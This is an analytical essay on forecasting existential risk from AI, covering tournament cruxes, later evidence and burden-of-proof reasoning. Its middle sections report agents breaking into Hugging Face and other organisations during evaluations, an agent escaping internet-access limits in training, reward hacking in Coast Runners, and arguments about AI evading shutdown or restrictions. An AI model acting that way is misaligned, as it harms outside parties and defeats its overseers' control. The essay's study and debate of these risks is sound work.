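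Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. The concerned group's most valuable question resolving by 2030 was the one about the alignment researchers. Of the nine sceptics who answered that question, seven said it would make no difference to them. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. The concerned group gave some weight to the superforecasters, but only about a sixth as much as to the alignment researchers.

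Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply planning to follow the crowd. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But if you think someone reasons badly about a subject, you can easily imagine them changing their mind for another bad reason.

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann helps explain how the disagreement could persist through so much discussion. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes it, two rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities, know each other's current probabilities, and know that the other is rational. The forecasters in 2023 could read each other's numbers on the forum, but they did not start with the same probabilities, and many doubted the other side's reasoning. Either of these is enough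 for reasonable people to keep disagreeing, so the theorem gives no grounds for calling one group irrational. It also doesn't show which group had the more accurate starting probabilities.

This fourth explanation fits what participants wrote, but nobody has tested it properly. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from comments and forecasts, and the recruits came from two communities with different habits. Superforecasters earn the title on short-range questions, where base rates work well, while many of the concerned participants work in a field that has to reason about systems nobody has built. The groups overlap somewhat, since several of the concerned participants also had strong records on short-range questions. A better test would be to give similar people an unrelated dispute and see whether they split over theory in the same way.

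Most of the questions from 2023 resolve by the end of 2030, and the answers will show which group predicted AI's development more accurately over those seven years. Rosenberg and colleagues left open how much a good record on those questions should count in favour of that group's forecast for 2100.

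## Judging whether later events have settled the dispute

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and events in 2026 have come close to settling some of the cruxes from 2023. So far, people have learned more from these results and events about how fast AI is improving than about how dangerous it is.

### The tournament's first scores

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical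 Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
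| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives likelihood ratios. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', so it supports the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by that factor. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to a single ratio than to 65. It also concerns only AI progress and is not direct evidence about extinction.

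The superforecasters predicted slower change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

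Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result supports the sceptics' view that the world usually changes slowly, at least over three years. It helps much less with extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change would score well in every year before an extinction happened.

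Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their forecasts of long-range risks up to 2100. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters worry less, as a sceptic might argue, or that they worry more, as a concerned forecaster might argue from the surprising benchmark scores. However, 38 questions on several subjects give only an imprecise measure of anyone's skill, which makes any real connection between skill and worry look weaker than it is. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong connection but only weak evidence against a modest one.

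### Forecasts since the tournament

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Less than a year later, Alexander wrote that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

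The event coming early doesn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong, but if the experts thought it equally likely in each year until then, they were giving it only about a 6% chance in the first year. If the proof stands, it is another case of AI moving faster than the typical expert expected. The experts also disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Still, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

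In the spring of 2026, the panel returned to the question of when AGI will arrive, this time defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they reach that agreement, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

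So the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. But agreement about timing is unlikely to end the dispute, since the two groups from 2023 also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100.

### The 2023 cruxes in October 2026

The most useful crux from 2023 was whether METR or a similar group would find that the leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues required the models to show this in real conditions or a close simulation, and let the evaluators decide what counted as effective. If several evaluators disagreed, a panel would work out what most of them believed.

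Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *RepliBench* (2025) that the best models could do many of the tasks involved in replication but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that by summer 2025 the best models succeeded at more than 60% of such tasks in simplified tests, up from under 5% in 2023.

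In 2026, AI companies also lost control of some of their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision). METR's independent investigation in August described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped the run.

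None of these incidents would settle the replication question. An agent can break into another company's computers without copying itself, paying for somewhere to run the copy, or resisting shutdown. An evaluator would also have to conclude that the leading models could do all three, and a company's report of a break-in does not meet that requirement. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

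A less prominent crux fits the incidents much better. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost them at least $10 million, after it had shown at least one listed kind of "power-seeking behaviour". The list includes hacking on the system's own initiative and taking steps to get around its developers' attempts to limit it. These behaviours count under this wording whatever the system was trying to achieve.

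The July attack probably meets the condition about behaviour, though a judge might ask how far an agent in a hacking test is acting on its own initiative. Whether OpenAI tried to disable "an AI system" is much less clear. Stopping the agents would count if the system is the group of running agents, but not if it is the trained model they were all copies of, because stopping some copies for a while leaves the model intact. The question was written in 2023, when nobody had much reason to consider hundreds of copies.

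The table shows the status of this crux and four others. The percentages are medians from 2023. Each pair of risk figures shows the forecast probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance given by concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk forecast: if yes / if no | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
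| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | Only parts found |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after power-seeking behaviour | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% | Arguable |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% | Yes, if the Navier–Stokes proof stands |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.1% | No |
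| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | 10% / 26% | 0.05% / 0.11% | No |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other as one person's would be. In the mathematics row, the sceptics gave the event twice the probability that the concerned group did. If a panel accepts the proof, it will be evidence that the sceptics had the better picture of near-term AI, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If a panel also decides that the shutdown question has resolved positively, the ratio for that question will be 6 in favour of the concerned group.

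The mathematics result would also barely change the disagreement about catastrophe. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a proof, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried with one than without. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, so the small difference may mean nothing. But neither group had considered such a result important to the risk, even though it astonished mathematicians.

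### How people have read the incidents

In 2023, the participants had already disagreed about what it would mean if evaluators found that AI could replicate. Xander, from the concerned group, would raise a forecast of 35% by ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe, also concerned, would be a little less worried, since evaluators good enough to discover such abilities by 2030 might help prevent the worst outcomes. Riley expected both effects and didn't know which would be larger. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the models might only just pass, that being able to escape is different from escaping, and that a positive finding would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

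All these replies can be adapted to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. A concerned reader can say that the theory predicted this, since a system with a harmless goal did something harmful because it was useful. A sceptic can accept the same facts and say that the agents were trying to do well in a badly contained test, that nobody died, and that the company noticed and responded.

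The attack does weaken the common argument that AI isn't dangerous because software has no desires, since the software pursued an aim that its developers didn't intend, whatever we call the state that produced the behaviour. In a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers mainly objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and that people who know the subject have already answered.

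Gowers, who used to worry more about climate change, has moved from dismissing extinction by AI to being very unsure about it. He threw away an earlier draft of his post and started again, partly because he had since learned more disturbing details about the Hugging Face attack. He had also read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day of receiving it and joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, so we can't tell how much the attack itself changed his mind. He did not adopt the concerned group's 20% or any other figure, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

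The exchange between Alexander and Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026 is partly an argument about whose predictions have held up. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. He thinks every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies with an example from 2022, when the scientist Gary Marcus noticed that language models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander also cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a given benchmark, whether it tests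 grammar or software engineering.

Although Alexander chose the examples, they are fair evidence that Pinker underestimated how quickly language models would improve. They don't test Pinker's point about observation, because a mathematician can check a proof without doing an experiment. They also don't have much bearing on extinction. If Pinker accepted that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, he would be agreeing with the median sceptic in 2023, who still put the risk at 0.12%.

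### Why the evidence moves so few people

An event can help show which of two forecasters is right only if they gave it different probabilities. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that by 2030 AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and the median sceptic gave 70%. If this happens, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts will be less than 1.1, so it will be almost no evidence about which group understands the risk, even though programmers may lose their jobs as a result.

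Where the two sides did expect different things, the sceptics start with such low estimates that even a shocking result leaves them far from the concerned group. One of the worst events on the 2023 list was a pair of disasters caused by AI, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. Even after that, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%, up from 0.1%. Such a small rise may be reasonable, because a terrible accident that people survive is still far from the end of humanity. The change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13, and the sceptic would need further evidence with a ratio of about 19 to reach 20%.

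Several such results could add up if they were independent, but the incidents of 2026 all involved agents that companies were testing or training. Similar training methods and containment weaknesses probably contributed to all of them. After hearing about the first, a forecaster should have found the others less surprising, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent incidents would. An incident of a quite different kind, such as an AI manipulating an election on its own initiative, would add more.

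Evidence of safety is even harder to observe, because both sides expect any given year to pass without a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.12%, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. The first then gives each year about a 99.7% chance of passing safely, and the second gives it more than 99.99%. A safe year therefore favours the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of about 1.003.

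Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not settle the dispute, because the whole period would supply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 in favour of the sceptic. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally good would then give the sceptic's a 56% chance of being the better one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 167 in favour of the concerned forecaster, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

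The calculation changes if the concerned forecaster is more specific. She might say that the danger will be concentrated in the first ten years after AI surpasses people, with a 50% chance of catastrophe in that decade. Ten safe years would then count against her with a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a longer run of safe periods after similar warnings would count heavily. Forecasters who want events to be able to correct them should therefore say when they expect the danger to appear and what they expect to come before it, though most forecasts for 2100 include neither.

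Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as may have happened with some of the faults that engineers repaired before Y2K. Suppose someone warns that a company's methods have a 30% chance of causing a serious accident. The company changes its methods, the chance falls to 3%, and there is no accident. The probability of that outcome was 97% if the warning was right, and nearly 100% if there had never been any danger. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so the absence of an accident is almost no evidence of whether the warning was justified.

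AI companies are already reacting in ways that will make later events hard to interpret. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the July attack. If the next few years pass without a similar attack, concerned people can credit such precautions, and sceptics can say that the attack was never a sign of worse to come. Comparing companies that took a precaution with otherwise similar ones that didn't would help more than waiting, but there are only a few leading companies and they copy one another.

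New rules have the same ambiguity. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a regulation might lower the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to force the government to act. A forecaster can therefore become more worried after a law passes without thinking the law is bad.

People also argue about what a result means once it is known. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown by 2030, a concerned participant might imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a program passing a laboratory test on a technicality. They could give very different forecasts of what would follow, even though they would react the same way to either event. When a particular event does occur, each may say it wasn't the kind they had in mind.

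Agreeing on the measurement in advance doesn't solve this problem. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants predicted how much several hypothetical developments would speed up AI progress and how they would change society. METR reports that people still disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. A survey of 18 people can't show how common each view is, but it was worth trying because participants had to commit to predictions before they knew the result.

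### Whether the danger could be invisible to tests

Perhaps no safe test could settle the dispute. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economists' observation that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They point out that nobody should test it directly without already being confident that it is false, and that even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI, which would add to any danger. That leaves theoretical models, and they ask what such a model would have to contain.

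Their example is a rocket that Alice has pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A very crude model could help them check whether he is right, but a model in which the Moon stands still could not, however accurate it was in other ways. A model must include whatever the argument depends on, but it doesn't otherwise need to be realistic.

The argument for extinction has four main steps. People can't state exactly what they value, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are very hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it could use almost anything in them as a resource. Large enough disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. Finally, restrictions would not hold a powerful enough AI, because it could act through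 people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

Each step rules out some models. If the AI in a simulation chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", nobody can learn from it whether a badly stated goal leads to harm. An informative model must also let the AI alter almost anything around it, include an outcome that represents extinction, and contain at least one of the ways around restrictions. Its designers must have tried to make it resemble reality. To prove anything about the model, experts would have to find the best strategy for each goal and show that it was the best. They can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world. Since each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated, a model simple enough to solve may leave out the danger. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that, whether or not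 the risk is real, current scientific methods might be unable to detect what would cause it.

This is a good reason to distrust simple simulations, whichever side they support. A simulation in which the AI wipes everyone out is no more informative than one in which it behaves well if both leave out a step the argument depends on. The same point is a weaker reason to distrust other kinds of evidence. Kovarik and colleagues accept that an environment too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

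Researchers can also test the steps separately. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, developers rewarded an AI for points, and it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. This is clear evidence that an AI can satisfy a goal's wording and defeat its purpose, even though nothing in the game could represent human extinction. The incidents of 2026, in which agents got past limits their developers had expected to hold, are evidence for part of the last step. Neither example shows that disruption would grow until it killed everyone, which is the step the sceptics doubt most.

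The hypothesis is also about an AI with unlimited power, while the dispute is about what happens by 2100. Even if nearly any goal would be fatal when pursued with unlimited power, the risk this century could still be 0.1% if nobody builds an AI close to that powerful in time. A forecaster who had a proof of the hypothesis would still need to know how much power is too much, which Kovarik and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

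When a test would give the same result whether or not the danger is real, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's forecast. A sceptic might say that a danger no test can detect is an extraordinary claim that people should reject. That would be fair if the concerned group were offering the lack of evidence as a reason for alarm.

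## Deciding who must prove what while the dispute lasts

AI companies are releasing new models and governments are deciding whether to restrain them, while nobody knows whether the concerned group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12% is nearer the truth. Courts and drug regulators have long had to act on questions they couldn't settle. They use rules about who loses when the evidence falls short, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

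### How courts and drug regulators share out mistakes

In an English or American court, the side with the burden of proof loses if it fails to make its case, and the standard of proof is how strong that case must be. A lender suing over an unpaid debt must show that the debt is more likely than not to exist, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Some arithmetic shows why the standards differ. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose a court therefore treats a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the probability of guilt is p, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p) and acquitting has an expected harm of p. Convicting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the debt case, a mistake costs either side about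 the same sum, so the threshold is 50%.

Emergency rooms, by contrast, give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they send home very few people with a dangerous condition. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) borrow this example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. If missing such a patient is 200 times as bad as giving an unnecessary test, a doctor should test anyone whose chance of heart trouble is above about 0.5%.

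American drug law puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed about 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, it also required them to show that the drug works. Without this evidence, a drug stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Congress set nearly the opposite rule for dietary supplements in 1994. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to show that a supplement is unsafe before forcing it off the market.

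When the burden of proof is on a drug's developer, late approval harms patients whom the drug would have saved. Approval also doesn't prove that a drug is safe. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Regulators accept this uncertainty partly because they can withdraw a drug once they see harm. Nobody could withdraw an AI system after an existential catastrophe, and developers can't estimate the risk of one by running thousands of separate trials.

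### When a precaution is worth its cost

The reasoning about mistakes also gives a rule for precautions against AI. A precaution is worth taking if

**probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost**

Suppose a testing programme costs 1 unit and would remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. It is therefore worth funding under the higher median but not the lower, even if everyone agrees about the programme, its price and the loss. If the loss is 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the programme is worth funding under both forecasts, though only narrowly under the sceptics'.

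| Loss | Threshold | Value of the programme at 20% | Value at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 1.2 |
| 80,000 | 0.0125% | 1,600 | 9.6 |

In the last row, one unit is $100 billion and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. On that scale, a loss of 1,000 units is about a year of world output, which is far too little for the death of everyone.

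Some of the 2023 sceptics would have supported precautions without this calculation, because they considered even a 1% risk high. Researchers differ about as much as forecasters do. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the least worried quarter put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and the most worried quarter said 25% or more. A 1% threshold would divide the researchers too, though most would be above it.

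The two groups could agree on cheap safeguards, but they disagree again when a precaution is expensive. Suppose a long halt to the development of the most advanced AI would halve the risk but lose $100 trillion of benefits, or 1,000 units. Even if the loss from a catastrophe is set at 80,000 units, the halt is worthwhile only if the risk without it exceeds 2.5%. The concerned group's median estimate is above that threshold, and the sceptics' median is below it.

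The probability in the rule has to be the risk *without* the precaution. A commenter on Hanania's post points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrain AI. If someone puts the risk at 0.12% because she expects strict regulation, and would put it at 2% otherwise, she can't use the lower figure to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

### How seriously to take a warning

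In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian who then directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Many leading AI scientists had raised the alarm, and *Nature* had no comparable body of research to show they were wrong. Price and Connelly claimed only that nobody had done enough work to dismiss the risk, and took no side on its size.

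The threshold rule supports them as long as the response is modest. Reading the arguments and funding some research are small steps compared with a halt, so even a small probability justifies them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, however, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) warns that even worrying about AI can distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a fair answer for a government, which has separate agencies for separate dangers, but a weaker one for a newspaper reader.

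Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised a delay because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. A NASA manager said he was "appalled", and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Robert Lund, one of those managers, later told the official inquiry that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had worrying data but no proof, so they lost the argument once the burden of proof moved to the people who wanted to wait.

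Price and Connelly suggest the rate of serious airline accidents, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is loose, since airlines make 100,000 flights a day and humanity has only one future. The sceptics' median is about 12,000 times this limit, so almost nobody's forecast would fall within it. The limit alone is also not enough to decide what to do. If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each, eliminating a 1 in 10 million risk of losing them all is worth $800 million. That would pay for a good deal of research, but it would hardly justify giving up a technology that people expect to cure diseases.

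### Whether developers must show that AI is safe

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that, as with any other product, the developer must show that an AI system is safe, whatever it learns and for as long as people use it. On this view, safety researchers don't have to show that it is dangerous. He suggests an "FDA for algorithms" and quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that it could be too late by the time anyone had removed the uncertainty about superintelligence.

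Yampolskiy's comparison is right for drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, but not for most products. A company can start selling a new toaster or web browser in the United States without a safety regulator's permission, and a customer who is hurt usually has to prove that the product was defective. He therefore needs a reason to treat AI like a drug, and his best one is that the harm might be enormous and permanent.

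The standard of proof causes more trouble than the burden. Yampolskiy compares proving AI safe to showing that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, which he considers impractical. In an earlier paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that people can't fully control advanced AI, and that "safer" AI isn't good enough when extinction is at stake. If developers must prove complete safety, and complete safety is impossible, the rule amounts to a ban. A ban might be right, but the case for it would depend on how likely a catastrophe is and what people would lose without AI, which are the questions that assigning the burden of proof was supposed to avoid.

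*Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard that developers might meet. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy and wouldn't try even if it could. Eventually, people might also defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust. Inability is the easiest of these to test, since a model that fails at every dangerous task is probably harmless, but it is also the first argument to stop working, because each new generation of models succeeds at more of the tasks.

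### What a government may impose on people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from legitimacy as well as from the missing reference class in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they later reissued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, especially if the policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify would take something valuable from many companies and users because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

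Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts in private decisions, and they accept that governments neglect catastrophes. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they endorse expected-value reasoning about pandemics and cite a 2019 report that warned of a virus killing 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, which comes to $8 billion to $16 billion a year for eight billion people. With lives again valued at $1 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at least 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000, depending on the cost and the death toll. Historians can point to several pandemics on that scale, so a government could defend the estimate in public. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore consistent in treating AI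 differently.

Their principle seems to apply to developers as well as states. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and developers expose those people to whatever risk there is without asking them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs a better reason to use force than a company needs to operate, and many liberals would agree. But states already require licenses for nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and they don't wait for an accident to do so. The principle is strongest against burdensome restrictions that rest only on a disputed forecast.

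Many precautions are worth taking without first deciding who bears the burden of proof. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts claims that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. It recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen, and expects the useful measures to be less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose. Better computer security, for instance, would be worth having whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI pursuing its own aims.

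### The precautionary principle and very small probabilities

The precautionary principle is the best-known general rule for acting before proof. Its milder version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone who accepts the threshold rule would object to this version, since "cost-effective" requires comparing costs and benefits. Yampolskiy prefers a stronger version, taken from a paper criticizing the principle by the philosophers Søren Holm and John Harris. It requires measures that prevent the possible harm even if "the causal link is weak and the harm is unlikely to occur".

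The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because precautions carry dangers too. Germany began closing its nuclear plants early after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that fossil-fuel plants, mainly coal, replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

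A precaution against AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a halt would remove 10% of the risk from AI but also delay new vaccines, adding 0.02 percentage points to the risk of extinction from a pandemic. Under the concerned group's estimate of a 20% risk from AI, the halt removes 2 percentage points, far more than it adds. Under the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, it removes only 0.012 points, so it makes extinction more likely. Placing a higher value on the future doesn't justify the halt in that case, because extinction by disease would destroy the same future.

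This also helps with the complaint that huge stakes let tiny probabilities determine policy. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. Yampolskiy comes close to it when he writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", seems to count against the sceptics. But if the stakes are infinite, the smallest chance that AI would save humanity from some other disaster also has infinite value, so the calculation supports both building AI and banning it.

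The disputed forecasts are far too large to raise this problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 isn't Pascalian, and probably wouldn't be if it were a few orders of magnitude smaller, but that one in ten billion reasonably would be. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws a similar line, arguing that people can learn to reason about 1 in 10,000 but only confuse themselves at one in a billion. By that standard, the sceptics' median of about 1 in 830 is large enough to reason about, but Claire could fairly refuse to let her forecast of one in a billion govern her decisions. The same test applies to the chance that a precaution prevents the catastrophe. If a small research grant would remove a millionth of a 0.12% risk, that chance is about one in a billion.

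### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have occasionally had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than the reaction would release, so the reaction would die out. The army tested the first bomb in July 1945.

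Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in September 2026, argues from this that the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability, and that AI researchers should examine catastrophic claims with the same discipline. It mainly criticises a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

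The article is right about severity, and right to want evidence for Amodei's particular warning. His claim concerns what AI systems can do in the near future, which his company can test and most outsiders can't, so it is reasonable to ask him to show what he knows. But the physicists of 1942 set out to show that the air wouldn't burn, rather than waiting for Teller to prove that it would, and on the article's own account they kept investigating "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". In the terms used here, Teller's idea carried a heavy evidential burden and failed to meet it, while the decision burden stayed with the people who wanted to explode the bomb.

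In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive during the project, that limit would have meant accepting up to 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later denied that there had ever been any such chance. Either way, the scientists faced a single question in a field whose basic laws they knew.

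Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the comparison. But AI has nothing comparable to the 1942 case, since no equation relates a system's design to the goals it will eventually have. AI developers therefore couldn't meet the standard of 1942 today. The precedent doesn't settle whether this means the standard is unsuitable for AI, as a sceptic could conclude, or that AI isn't ready, as a concerned reader could.

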